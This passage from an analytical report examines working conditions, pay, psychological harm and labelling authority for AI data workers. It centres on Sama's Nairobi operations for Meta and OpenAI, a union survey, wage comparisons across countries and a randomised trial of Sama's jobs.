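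### Moderating Facebook from Nairobi

Sama began moderating Facebook posts in Nairobi in 2019. It soon handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). In 2022, TIME reported that moderators had about 50 seconds to decide on each video.

Facebook needed people who understood languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Zulu, so Sama recruited in other African countries and brought the recruits to Nairobi. Several told TIME they had applied for what they thought were call-centre jobs and learned what the work involved only after signing a contract and moving to Kenya. Sama denied any wrongdoing and called its hiring transparent.

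If the moderators were right, the timing left them with few options. Someone from Nairobi who hated the job could resign and go home, but a recruit from abroad had to pay for housing in an unfamiliar city and usually needed the employer's sponsorship to work in Kenya.

Hellerstein interviewed one such recruit, identified by the pseudonym Wabe. He had taught science to university students in his home country before joining Sama. After a few weeks in the job, he recognised friends in the material he reviewed. Facebook valued moderators like Wabe for their local knowledge, which also made them more likely to see people and places they knew.

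Sama had originally looked for people with little education or work experience, but the moderators were often well educated and experienced. The five union officers who helped write *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* all have university degrees, in subjects including psychology and international relations. Three of them had worked for Sama. The company needed people with language skills for this project, and it's doubtful that hiring graduates from several countries still counts as impact sourcing.

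Daniel Motaung, a moderator from South Africa, led an attempt to form a union in 2019. Sama dismissed him in a letter stating that his actions had put the relationship with Facebook at great risk, according to TIME reporting cited by Vota. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Both reasons may have played a part, but the letter shows that managers had the client in mind when they dismissed him.

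Motaung later sued Sama and Meta, and other moderators followed. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal troubles to Kenya's president. The government promotes outsourcing as a remedy for youth unemployment, so it had an interest in the company's success.

Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop moderating content, and it cut about 200 jobs, roughly 3% of its workforce. Gonzalez said later that year that she regretted taking on the Facebook work. Sama gave up the most harmful work it did for Meta but still depended on the company for data-labeling work.

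### Labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI

In late 2021, OpenAI hired Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI wanted software that could recognise such text and keep it out of ChatGPT's answers and its training data. About three dozen workers in Kenya read the passages and sorted them into categories.

Most of what is publicly known about this project comes from a TIME investigation published in January 2023. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them more than 1,000 words long. Sama said the number was 70 per shift. That works out to two to four minutes per passage by the workers' count and almost eight by Sama's. Workers took home less than $2 an hour, a small fraction of the hourly rate OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama.

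One worker told TIME that he had recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual passage. "That was torture," he said. Mophat Okinyi, who checked other people's labels at Sama and later became an officer of the African Content Moderators Union, said the work made him withdrawn and suspicious of people, and that his marriage broke down.

In February 2022, Sama also began to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some illegal under American law. Within weeks it cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months ahead of schedule. Sama said the request for illegal images had arrived after the project began, and that it had dismissed the employees who failed to get the request approved. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and that there had been a miscommunication.

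The cancellation ended the workers' exposure to this material, but most moved to projects that paid less, and others lost their jobs. These losses fell on annotators who were already poor, which helps to explain why some data workers want better conditions for disturbing work rather than a ban on it. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* likewise reports that the union's members object to how companies treat moderators, not to moderation itself.

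### Evidence of psychological harm

The strongest clinical evidence comes from the moderators' lawsuit against Meta and Sama. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 volunteers from among the 185 people in the case. He diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder and classed it as severe in 81% of the 144. The moderators' lawyers filed his findings with the court in December 2024.

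People can develop PTSD without being present at a traumatic event. The diagnostic manual that American psychiatrists use excludes events a person has only seen on a screen, unless they had to watch them for work.

A psychiatrist's assessment is much better evidence than a complaint in a questionnaire, but these volunteers were already seeking compensation, and Kanyanya did not compare them with moderators who hadn't sued. Most had left the job at least a year earlier, and nobody had assessed them before they started it. His findings show that a large group of Sama's moderators were seriously unwell long after the work had ended, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all its moderators became ill.

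It is harder to prove that the job alone made them ill. Some moderators came from countries at war and reviewed footage of the fighting, so they may have had other reasons for distress. Losing a job and going through a long court case can also harm mental health. Still, the moderators watched killings and sexual violence day after day, and it would be surprising if this had little to do with their symptoms.

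Meta said it requires its contractors to provide counselling, training, round-the-clock on-site support and private health care. It also said reviewers could blur images, mute the sound or switch to black and white. Sama said its culture "prioritizes the health and well-being of employees", and that workers on the OpenAI project could see licensed therapists alone or in groups. OpenAI said workers could refuse disturbing tasks without penalty.

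Workers on the OpenAI project told TIME that Sama's counselling sessions were rare, because managers wanted them to keep working, and did little good. A company can truthfully say that it provides therapists even if its production targets leave workers no time to see them. Blurring images may also help, but a moderator still has to look closely enough to judge them, and making OpenAI's text less graphic would have changed what the workers had to label.

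More former workers have since made similar claims. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a case against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company. One claimant accuses them of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who stepped out of line. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for their working conditions. These cases show that the complaints are widespread, but they remain allegations until a court rules on them.

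### A union's survey of former moderators

The survey of 81 people in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* provides evidence about ordinary working conditions. Seventy-eight were current or former content moderators, 18 of whom had also labelled data. Of the 66 who gave a location, 62 lived in Kenya. Sama was the most common employer, named by 48 of the 68 people who answered that question.

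Workers could skip any question, so the number of answers varies.

| Topic | Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Shorter than six months, or no contract | 27 of 63 | 43% |
| Contracted hours | More than eight a day | 27 of 61 | 44% |
| Actual hours | More than eight a day | 38 of 62 | 61% |
| Monthly pay | $500 or less | 47 of 58 | 81% |
| Emotional stress | Reported as a problem | 54 of 63 | 86% |
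| Fear of reprisal for speaking up | Reported as a problem | 52 of 63 | 83% |
| Lack of psychological support | Reported as a problem | 47 of 63 | 75% |

The survey is not representative, since the union sent it to its own contacts and 67 of the 81 respondents (83%) were out of work. Some of the union officers who helped write the questions believe they lost their own jobs because of their activism. People with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. But former employees may be freer to describe a company honestly, especially if they feared reprisals while they worked there.

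The comparison between contracted and actual hours is more informative than overall discontent because it depends less on how people felt about the job. Of the 24 or so Sama workers whose contracts specified six to eight hours a day, 11 said they usually worked longer. At Majorel, which took over Facebook moderation from Sama, most respondents worked their contracted hours. Only ten or so respondents had worked there, so the difference could be due to chance.

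Most respondents, 34 of 58, earned between $251 and $500 a month. The paper reports that 72% earned $500 or less, but this figure leaves out five people who earned less than $100. Including them raises it to 81%. The paper compares these wages with average earnings of $590 in Kenya. Sama employed both the lowest-paid respondents and all nine who earned more than $500.

Fear of reprisal was about as common among former Sama workers (79%) as among those from Majorel (73%), so Sama was probably not unusual in this respect. Fairwork, a research project that rates employers, described "a broader culture of fear" at Sama and gave the company five points out of ten in 2023. It noted that Sama's managers had responded to its findings and promised improvements.

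### Smart glasses and 1,108 redundancies

By early 2026, Sama's annotators in Nairobi were reviewing video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which have a camera and an AI assistant. Several people who worked on the project told Swedish journalists that they had seen footage of people having sex and using the bathroom. The story spread around the world in early March.

Meta replied that photos and videos are private to users. It said people review some AI content to improve its products, and that it gets "clear user consent" for this. But consent from the person wearing the glasses doesn't cover everyone they film, and a partner or stranger may not know the camera is on.

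Annotators also had little control over what they saw. Grace, the worker who spoke to Arends, did all her tasks in Meta's software, so Meta presumably chose which clips to show her. Sama could train its staff and keep phones out of the room, but it probably could not remove intimate footage before an annotator opened it.

Meta then ended its contract with Sama and said Sama did not "meet our standards". On April 16, Sama announced the redundancies. It said it had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama issued the notices under Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which entitles redundant workers to at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. A worker with the average tenure of about two years would have been owed roughly a month's pay.

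A total of 1,108 people lost their jobs, more than five times as many as when Sama left content moderation in 2023. Vota points out that impact sourcing had assumed workers would leave one at a time, with new skills and a better job ahead of them. Instead, they all started looking for work in the same city in the same month, with similar experience. He argues that donors and development banks checked Sama's working conditions but never considered what would happen if its main client left.

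His criticism applies to other vendors. Appen also cut jobs after Google ended its contract, and it had never promised to reduce poverty. But sudden job losses do more damage to a model that recruits people because they have few other options. A donor that wanted to protect these workers could have asked Sama to limit its reliance on any one client, or to keep a reserve for redundancies. Either would have raised Sama's costs in a market where clients can easily find cheaper vendors.

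### What caused the collapse

Sama and its critics agree that the loss of Meta's work was the immediate cause of the redundancies, but they disagree about why Meta left. Meta's statement did not specify which standards Sama had failed to meet, so outsiders can't check the claim. The timing suggests that the smart-glasses reports contributed to Meta's decision. Grace's account of task queues emptying on the night the Swedish article came out supports this, though it is one worker's recollection.

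Even if the reports prompted the decision, Meta could have had different motives. It may have found that Sama broke its privacy or security rules, wanted to distance itself from bad publicity, or wanted to punish a vendor whose staff had talked to journalists. Workers have reason to suspect retaliation, given how many of them feared it before 2026, but their suspicion doesn't prove that Meta retaliated.

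The cause of the liquidation is less certain. On November 9, Perrigo reported that Sama was selling its assets and had blamed lawsuits in its letter to creditors. The 30 moderators in Muthoni's report want 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, an average of 120 million each. Legal costs can ruin a company, and a claim of that size can deter lenders, investors and new clients long before a court rules on it.

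But Sama had been fighting lawsuits since 2022 and had stayed in business. It collapsed about seven months after the redundancies, which suggests that losing Meta's business mattered at least as much. The two causes may also have reinforced each other, since lower revenue would have left Sama with less money for lawyers. Only Sama's accounts could show how much each contributed. Its letter to creditors gives managers' explanation of the failure, and they had reason to emphasise the lawsuits over the loss of a client that had found their work inadequate.

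Critics put more of the blame on Meta. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on Africa's technology sector, published a statement titled "How Kenya Is Paying for Meta's Unlawful Behaviour". Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports that the Lab wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and stricter rules for outsourcing firms. The Lab argues that workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefited from their labour avoids responsibility. The liquidation makes this problem more urgent, because anyone who wins a claim against Sama may have to compete with its other creditors for whatever money is left.

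## How location sets pay, and whether the jobs leave workers better off

Sama said its jobs lifted people out of poverty, while many of its former workers say it underpaid them. Both claims can be true, because a salary can be more than a worker would earn elsewhere in Nairobi but only a small part of what the client pays for her time.

### Three ways to measure pay

The effective hourly wage is a worker's earnings divided by all the hours she works, including unpaid ones. For example, if an annotator spends 40 minutes looking for tasks and then earns $4 for an hour of doing them, she has worked 100 minutes. Her effective wage is $2.40 an hour, 40% less than the $4 rate.

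Platform workers often work unpaid hours. Those surveyed by Fairwork (2022) spent an average of more than 8.5 unpaid hours a week on activities like searching for tasks and taking qualification tests. About a third had completed a task without being paid. For a later survey, Fairwork (2025) interviewed Alejandra (a pseudonym), a social science graduate in Peru who worked on Appen for six to nine hours a day, including unpaid training. She aimed to earn $10 to $15 a day, which works out to between $1.11 and $2.50 an hour. Some days she made only $1 or $3.

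Unpaid time also lowers effective hourly pay in richer countries. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes people who trained chatbots for Scale AI's platform Outlier. A worker in Portugal estimated earning about $4 an hour after counting all unpaid work, and one in the United States estimated less than $5.

A worker's share of the contract price is her hourly pay divided by what the client pays the vendor for that hour. If the client pays $10 and she gets $2, her share is 20%. Outsiders can rarely calculate this share because vendors and clients keep their prices secret.

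The third measure compares pay with a local standard, such as the minimum wage, average earnings or a living wage, which should cover a decent life for a worker and her dependants. Fairwork (2025) reports in its second assessment of Sama that the company's lowest salary in Kenya rose to $238.40 a month that August. This was above the legal minimum, but only about 40% of the $590 that the African moderators' survey gave as average earnings in Kenya, and below independent estimates of a living wage. Sama said it used an established method to calculate a living wage, but it left dependants out of the food costs.

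### What happened to OpenAI's $12.50 an hour

The best evidence of how much of a client's payment reaches workers comes from OpenAI's contracts with Sama for labelling violent and sexual text. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew on internal documents and payslips. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and workers took home about $1.32 to $2 of that after tax, or 11% to 16%, depending on seniority and performance.

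Sama gave a higher range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, or 12% to 30% of the $12.50 price, but would not say which jobs paid near the top. It said the price covered all the project's costs, including infrastructure, benefits, and salaries for quality analysts and team leaders.

The money that didn't reach the labellers was not all profit, but the analysts' pay explains little of the difference. Suppose one analyst earning $2 an hour checked the work of five labellers earning $1.32. The analyst's pay would add 40 cents to each hour of labelling, bringing the combined pay to $1.72, or 14% of the price. The rest would cover taxes, benefits, team leaders, offices, sales staff and any profit. Only Sama's accounts could show how much went to each.

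Labellers received a basic salary of $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for working with explicit material. When Sama cancelled the project, those who moved to other work lost the bonus, which had made up 29% of their fixed pay.

Perrigo also compares their pay with the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, then $1.52 an hour. The lowest take-home pay was 13% below this, although minimum wages normally apply before tax. Kenya has different minimum wages for different jobs, so the same salary can look generous or ordinary depending on which one it is compared with. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, put average pay for Sama's entry-level workers at $301 a month, including benefits, and call it generous because it was about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. A receptionist earning $1.52 an hour for the same 22 nine-hour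 shifts would also have made $301, though the two figures are from slightly different years.

### Evidence of different pay for the same work

A single project that recruits in several countries can test whether people there earn different amounts for the same work, which average wages don't show. *GENDIS* (2026) used three annotators in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria to label YouTube comments about gender from their own countries. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) recruited participants for a study of cultural values through local vendors in four Asian countries. Recruitment adverts offer a rougher comparison. One Scale AI advert gave an average rate for coding experts in India, and another gave a range of averages for the United States.

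| Work | What the figure measures | Rates by country | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling YouTube comments | Daily pay | India $4.40, Nigeria $8.60, Kenya $10.47–13.92 | 3.2 |
| Study of cultural values | Hourly price, including the vendor's costs | China $15, South Korea $18.50, Japan and Singapore $28.50 | 1.9 |
| Coding tasks for AI training | Average hourly pay | India $13.75, United States $20.50–32.50 | 2.4 |

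The pay gap between India and Kenya is striking because both belong to the Global South. The institution behind *GENDIS* set its rates by both country and consultant level. The Indian annotators were all in their twenties, while two of the three Kenyans were in their thirties, so seniority may explain part of the gap.

The two adverts may also describe different groups of coders, since only the American one specifies a skill tier. But both list location as a factor in pay. Scale had told reporters investigating its Venezuelan workforce that it set pay by project, not by country. That may have been true of labelling road images at the time, but it isn't true of these coding jobs.

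Fairwork's surveys cover far more people. Silva cites its finding that data workers in the Global South have substantially worse conditions than those in the North, even when they do the same tasks for the same client and perform at least as well. These conditions include more than pay. For its 2025 ratings, Fairwork surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries, with at most 70 from each global platform. It doesn't aim for representative samples, so the data can identify common problems but can't be used to estimate a wage gap between, say, Kenya and Germany.

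The International Labour Organization has clearer figures, though they are now old. For its report *Digital Labour Platforms*, Berg et al. (2018) surveyed 3,500 workers in 75 countries on five platforms for very small tasks. According to Gizmodo, average earnings were $4.70 an hour in North America, $2.22 in Asia and the Pacific, and $1.33 in Africa. Workers in North America earned about 3.5 times as much as those in Africa.

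Workers in the Global North and Global South did not always do the same work. Berg and Rani (2021) found that platforms explicitly steered less desirable tasks towards the Global South. Bot Populi's *In Search of Flexibility* points out that the best-paid tasks, such as writing content, were often open only to Americans, which explains part of the earnings gap between American and Indian workers. A platform can therefore pay everyone the same rate for a task and still produce unequal earnings.

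Unpaid work can widen the pay gap. *Digital Arbitrage*, based on a survey of 699 workers in 74 countries, argues that people in poorer and more marginal places do a disproportionate share of it. The form of payment can matter too. A Nigerian worker on Mechanical Turk told Fairwork that they were paid in gift cards but wanted money in a bank account.

An account's location is valuable enough that people trade accounts registered in other countries. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a journalist joined a messaging group whose organiser, using a Kenyan phone number, offered verified Outlier accounts based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. In such deals, the account's owner and the worker split the pay. With an equal split, a worker who already has access to the platform gains only if the foreign rate is more than twice the local one. Workers in countries the platform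 has shut out gain at almost any rate, which may explain some of the demand in Kenya, where Remotasks closed workers' accounts in 2024.

### Why pay depends on location

A vendor has to pay enough to draw people away from their other options. If an annotator's best alternative in Nairobi pays $1.20 an hour, an offer of $1.40 may be enough. The same offer would attract almost nobody in Chicago, though the label is worth the same to the client wherever it is made. Moving work to a place where comparable labour costs less is called labour arbitrage, and the client and the vendor can share the savings.

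Many employers base their rates on the local minimum wage. *CrossNews-UA* (2025) paid annotators 26 cents to compare two news articles, based on Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour. An annotator had to finish a pair about every 14 minutes to earn the minimum. Workers seem to have been content. They gave the project an average rating of 4.98 out of five for fairness, which covered pay, task design and how the organisers responded to them. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage in every country where it operates.

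Requiring employers to pay at least the local minimum wage protects workers from the worst offers, provided the employer counts all their hours. But it also preserves pay gaps between countries, since minimum wages differ so much. In 2025, only four of the 16 platforms that Fairwork rated provided enough evidence that most of their workers earned the local minimum wage. All four mainly offer freelance jobs or translation. The other 12 don't necessarily pay less than the minimum, because Fairwork's scores reflect only what it can confirm.

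An employer could instead pay everyone the same. Fairwork did this for its own survey, paying respondents in every country at least the British minimum wage for their time. That is affordable for a short questionnaire, but it would remove much of the reason to send a large annotation project abroad. Equal pay also may not be fair, because the same amount buys much more in some places than in others. Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets for detecting online abuse, had trouble setting fair rates even within one country. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes how Tattle's contributors differed in qualifications, location and living conditions.

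Employers have to pay enough to match workers' alternatives, and competition among workers pushes pay down towards that minimum. Platforms let in far more people than they have work for, and Berg and Rani say this oversupply drives payments down. A Kenyan freelancer on Fiverr told Fairwork that sellers from developing countries often felt they had to offer lower rates to compete. An Australian on the site also complained that competition was driving rates down, but she presumably had better options elsewhere.

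Buyers face much less competition than vendors do. According to Silva, almost 500 companies collect or label data for AI, but a handful of technology giants buy a large part of the work. That gives these buyers monopsony power, the ability to push prices below competitive levels. Vendors may have the same power over wages in towns with few other office jobs.

Clients' bargaining power alone can't explain why Kenyans earn less than Americans, since the same companies buy labour in both countries. It mainly affects who benefits from low wages. When many vendors compete for one client, the client can keep most of the savings. But OpenAI paid Sama six to nine times what its workers took home, so pressure from clients is not the only reason for low pay.

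### A randomised trial in Nairobi

Atkin and colleagues worked with Sama to test whether its jobs made workers better off. They assigned applicants at random because the people Sama hired might have done better than other young Kenyans even without the jobs. Sama recruited people aged 18 to 35 in Nairobi's low-income settlements, all with a high school certificate and good English. About 60% had no work at the start.

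The researchers divided the 1,115 applicants into three groups. The control group of 281 could not join Sama's training course or apply for its jobs for a year or two. Another 286 could take the course, which taught digital skills for five hours a day over ten days, but got no referral to Sama. The other 548 could take the course and then apply to Sama with a referral, though they still had to pass its interviews. The researchers surveyed everyone by phone about 16 months after the start and again at about two and a half years.

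| Outcome at the last survey | Control group | Effect of training only | Effect of training and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings, in Kenyan shillings | 13,440 | +2,033 (may be chance) | +4,973 |
| Unemployed | 30% | −1 point (may be chance) | −10 points |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | +0.7 (may be chance) | +6.0 |

People with a referral earned 37% more than the control group, with a gain of 60% for women and 26% for men. They also reported greater life satisfaction, had more savings and relied less on money from relatives. Some of the last interviews took place during the pandemic, when Sama's staff could work from home while many other people in Nairobi lost income, but the results were similar for those interviewed earlier.

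The 37% gain in earnings is an average for everyone with a referral, and only about half of them ever worked at Sama. If the referral helped only those who did, their gain was about twice as large, or roughly 10,000 shillings a month. However, much of the gain came from more work, since the referral group worked 22% more hours than the control group and earned only about 12% more per hour. Extra hours benefit people who want a full-time job and can't find one, but the trial is weaker evidence of a better hourly wage.

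A training programme without jobs can leave people worse off for a time. At the first follow-up, people who had only taken the course were doing slightly worse than the control group. The researchers suspect that the course raised hopes of a technical job that few could find, so some held out for one. Men later recovered by taking other kinds of work, while women's earnings remained low.

At the trial's first follow-up, the response rate was about 30 percentage points lower in the referral group, whose members were often at work when the interviewers called. This makes the early results less reliable, but the groups responded at similar rates in the last survey. By then, however, the difference between the referral group and those who had only trained was less certain. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

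A referral may also have given one applicant a job that another would otherwise have taken, so the trial measures the benefit to the people referred, not to Nairobi as a whole. The work included tasks such as labelling images and sorting data, but not moderating violent posts. Participants answered questions about life satisfaction but were not assessed for mental illness.

Two and a half years of data also cannot show whether the benefits last. People who had left Sama still earned more than the control group, which suggests that the experience was useful elsewhere, though they may have been stronger candidates to begin with. In *A Firm of One's Own*, Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues (2024) found that the initial income gains from two programmes for young women in Nairobi later disappeared. One programme offered training, equipment and mentoring, and the other offered a cash grant.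 Both encouraged self-employment, so a salaried job at Sama might have had more lasting effects.

### Can a job help workers and still exploit them?

Many economists defend low-wage export jobs by comparing them with workers' alternatives. In their view, a wage that looks terrible in California may still be the best offer in Nairobi, and banning the job or making it too expensive would take that offer away. Export work can also bring in foreign money and teach skills that people later use elsewhere. Atkin and colleagues see outsourcing as especially promising in Africa, where the population has grown faster than the number of formal jobs and many young people speak international languages.

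In their trial, access to the jobs raised incomes, which is unusually good support for this argument. Workers' reactions support it too. One worker told Perrigo that when Sama said it was ending the OpenAI project to protect staff from disturbing material, the staff replied that "it was a way to provide for our families". An Oxford Internet Institute study, based on 152 interviews and a survey of 456 workers, also found that the benefits of online gig work in Africa and South-East Asia included higher pay and more autonomy. The study covered many kinds of work besides data work, and it also described serious risks.

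Critics can accept all this and still call the arrangement exploitative. Philosophers use the term "mutually beneficial exploitation" for deals that leave both sides better off but give one side an unfairly small part of the gain because it has no good alternative. Wambalo, a Kenyan who labelled harmful content, made a similar complaint, Outsource Accelerator reports, objecting to companies that offer $2 in Kenya for a job that would pay $30 in the United States. The $30 figure is an illustration, not a documented rate, but the trial doesn't test his objection. It compared workers with people who had no referral to Sama, and didn't compare their pay with that of American counterparts or with what the client could afford.

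GIZ adds that workers' labels become part of a product the lead firm owns, but the workers get no share of its profits. The same is true of most employees, including many in rich countries. The complaint is stronger when workers also can't bargain over their wages, as is usual in data work.

Earnings don't show what workers can lose when they become ill. Alejandra, the Appen worker in Peru, had a torn retina in 2023 and paid $300 for laser surgery, almost a month's basic salary there. She then couldn't work for two months and earned nothing. Long hours at a screen may not have caused the tear, but an employee with sick pay and health insurance would have lost much less. Moderators risk years of mental illness. Workers on the OpenAI project got a $70 monthly bonus as compensation for explicit content, but they could hardly judge whether it was enough before they knew how the material would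 affect them.

Job insecurity also reduces the value of a wage. Fairwork found that Sama still gave none of its workers permanent contracts in October 2025, even those who had been there for years. Some of the 32 workers it interviewed lived "hand to mouth" or relied on loans. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) reports similar accounts of low wages at three of Sama's East African centres and disputes the company's claims about reducing poverty. These interviews don't contradict the trial, because a person can earn a third more than before and still have too little to save, which becomes a serious problem when a contract ends.

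The two sides disagree most about what would happen if pay rose. Defenders of the jobs fear that clients would move the work elsewhere or automate it. Under the OpenAI contract, doubling the lowest take-home pay from $1.32 to $2.64 an hour would have raised the hourly price by about 11%, to $13.82, ignoring taxes. Even then, the full price of an hour's work in Nairobi would have been less than the $14.50 an hour in wages that American workers earned in 2023 for rating Google's AI answers through Appen.

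A raise of that size would therefore probably not have moved the work to the United States, but it could have moved it to another low-wage country. A vendor that raises pay on its own takes that risk, while its competitors can keep their prices down. A lead firm could remove much of the risk by holding all its vendors to the same pay standard, one that is measured against local living costs and counts unpaid hours. The lead firm would have to pay more for the work and check that the extra money reached the workers.

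## Who decides what the labels mean and who gets credit

The client writes the categories and decides which answers are correct. An annotator may know far more than the client about the language of a post or the place it came from, but her knowledge counts only when it fits the instructions. Higher pay would not by itself give data workers a say in the labels they produce.

### How a worker's judgement becomes an error

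*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes Gonzalo, a Venezuelan data worker who labelled hateful posts on social media. The client gave him examples of what it considered hateful, but the posts he had to judge were rarely so simple. He said the client would not regard "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but a Latino would. If he followed his own reading, the client would mark his work as wrong.

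The worker had few ways to object. Many tasks on the platform he used offered only two choices, such as "hate speech" and "none", and workers could not send comments to the client. Some instructions warned that the client would ban and refuse to pay workers who gave poor answers.

Workers in an outsourcing office have more people to ask, but the client still makes the final decision. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* describes Elisabeth, a reviewer at a company in Buenos Aires, who was once certain of her interpretation until the client told her team that the work was all wrong. She concluded that she was the one who had misunderstood.

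Workers can also lose points for disagreeing with the majority. Suppose five people label each post and the majority's answer counts as correct. A worker who recognises a local insult that the other four miss is marked wrong. If this happens on three of every 20 posts, her accuracy score can't exceed 85%, even if she never makes a careless mistake. An engineer at a German company that buys labels told Miceli and Posada that "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines."

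### Why workers rarely challenge the categories

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang based *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* on 24 interviews and several weeks of observation in 2019. They visited the Buenos Aires company, which hired young people from poor neighbourhoods, and one in Sofia, Bulgaria, which hired refugees and migrants from the Middle East.

In one project in Sofia, annotators sorted faces in phone photos by sex, age and ethnicity. They found it easy, though the researchers had expected them to struggle with categories such as "Caucasian" and "Latino", or with deciding whether a woman was over 65. Ali, who managed the project, zoomed in on the skin around a person's eyes to show how clear the answer was.

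Miceli and colleagues see this ease as a sign of power, because people accept the client's categories as natural. Their interpretation is hard to test, since they could also have read open complaints as evidence of power. A simpler explanation is that annotators often don't know what the labels are for. On another project, Ali checked outlines of damaged cars without knowing what the client planned to build. An annotator who doesn't know that has little basis for proposing a better category.

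The Buenos Aires team kept deferring to clients even when a potential client let it invent its own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station. The team agreed on five, then began to argue about whether sports utility vehicles were cars. Some members felt uneasy without instructions, and the quality analyst said the team was trying to guess what the client would value most.

Miceli and Posada extended this research to three platforms in Venezuela, where they analysed 210 instruction documents, conducted 55 interviews and found more open disagreement. One client asked workers to sort faces into "White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian" or "Ambiguous", which made little sense to many of the Latin Americans doing the task. The researchers argue that poverty and dependence on the platforms kept workers from questioning such instructions.

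The two studies quote some of the same people, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Its evidence about categories is still strong because it comes from the clients' own documents. The evidence about why workers obey relies more on interviews, and the researchers found the Venezuelans through online groups of data workers.

Data work also has low status among the people who build AI systems. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States working in fields such as health and conservation. They call data the "most under-valued and de-glamorised aspect of AI" and describe "data cascades", in which early data problems compound and cause failures later. If developers gain little prestige from working on data, they have little reason to spend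 time on an annotator's doubts about a category.

### The case for central instructions

Annotators have to make some decisions the same way. If one labels a man asleep on a bench as a pedestrian and another ignores him, a driving model learns from contradictory examples. One client whose instructions Miceli and Posada collected had covered pedestrians sitting on the ground but not people lying down. The client later added a label for people lying down, which helps only if every annotator uses it.

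Clear rules also make datasets comparable. Saeeda found that ambiguous guidelines led annotators to interpret labels differently, and that a lack of common standards made it hard to compare or reproduce datasets. Workers in Buenos Aires and Sofia said clear instructions and fewer categories made their jobs easier. In content moderation, shared rules protect users by making decisions about their posts depend less on which moderator reviews them.

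*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a "negotiation card" to settle requirements before labelling starts. It includes a process for feedback and a record of changes to the guidelines. To reduce disagreement, the proposal also splits complicated rules into simple pairs, each linking something an annotator might see to the correct response.

That approach suits road scenes better than hate speech, where a worker can understand a rule and still think it is wrong. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), based on interviews with researchers, uses "mismatch" for any label a researcher would not want. It separates annotators' errors from cases where vague instructions allow several correct answers. Gonzalo's complaint fits neither description well, because he knew what the client wanted and disagreed with it.

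Vendors sometimes have more influence than annotators. One expert told Saeeda that clients often provided guidelines, but "we frequently revise them to improve efficiency". This shows that clients will accept changes from vendors, at least when they save time.

### What a majority vote leaves out

For a long time, most researchers treated disagreement between annotators as noise and removed it by combining answers. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic dialects, describes challenges to this view. Aroyo and Welty argued that people often disagree because the material is ambiguous. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected many judgements about whether one sentence follows from another and found that the disagreement persisted as they added more, so random mistakes alone could not explain it.

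Better instructions remove only part of the disagreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 trial examples to find and fix gaps in its rules, then had five people label each item. The remaining disagreement was concentrated in borderline cases. The paper also reports that all five people chose different labels only about 1% of the time, and takes this as evidence that the rules were clear. This is weak evidence, because five people guessing at random among five labels would all differ less than 4% of the time.

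*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers and argues that majority votes silence minorities. It cites jury learning, a method that lets a developer choose whose views a model should represent. Changing the make-up of the "jury" altered 14% of decisions about toxic content, which is a lot for a company that moderates millions of posts. Posada co-wrote this review, so it's more useful as a guide to the objections than as independent support for his earlier findings.

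Munir and colleagues describe a shift in annotation work from writing labels to checking ones suggested by a model. They cite evidence that checkers tend to accept plausible suggestions because disagreeing takes more effort. A worker who disagrees has to challenge the model's answer as well as the client's rule.

One alternative is to keep every annotator's answer. If three people call a post hateful and two don't, developers can train a model to predict that split instead of just "yes". The developers can then see that the post is contested, but a moderator or product manager still has to decide whether to remove it.

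### Guidelines written for other countries

Many of the hate-speech tasks that Miceli and Posada examined covered only attacks on groups protected by American law. That law does not protect economic class, and caste systems elsewhere don't fit its categories well. Image labelling could also depend on American vocabulary. Yolima, a worker in Venezuela, made most of her mistakes labelling parts of the bathroom because she didn't know what Americans would call them. Workers wrote guides in Spanish to help one another, but these explained the client's categories without changing them.

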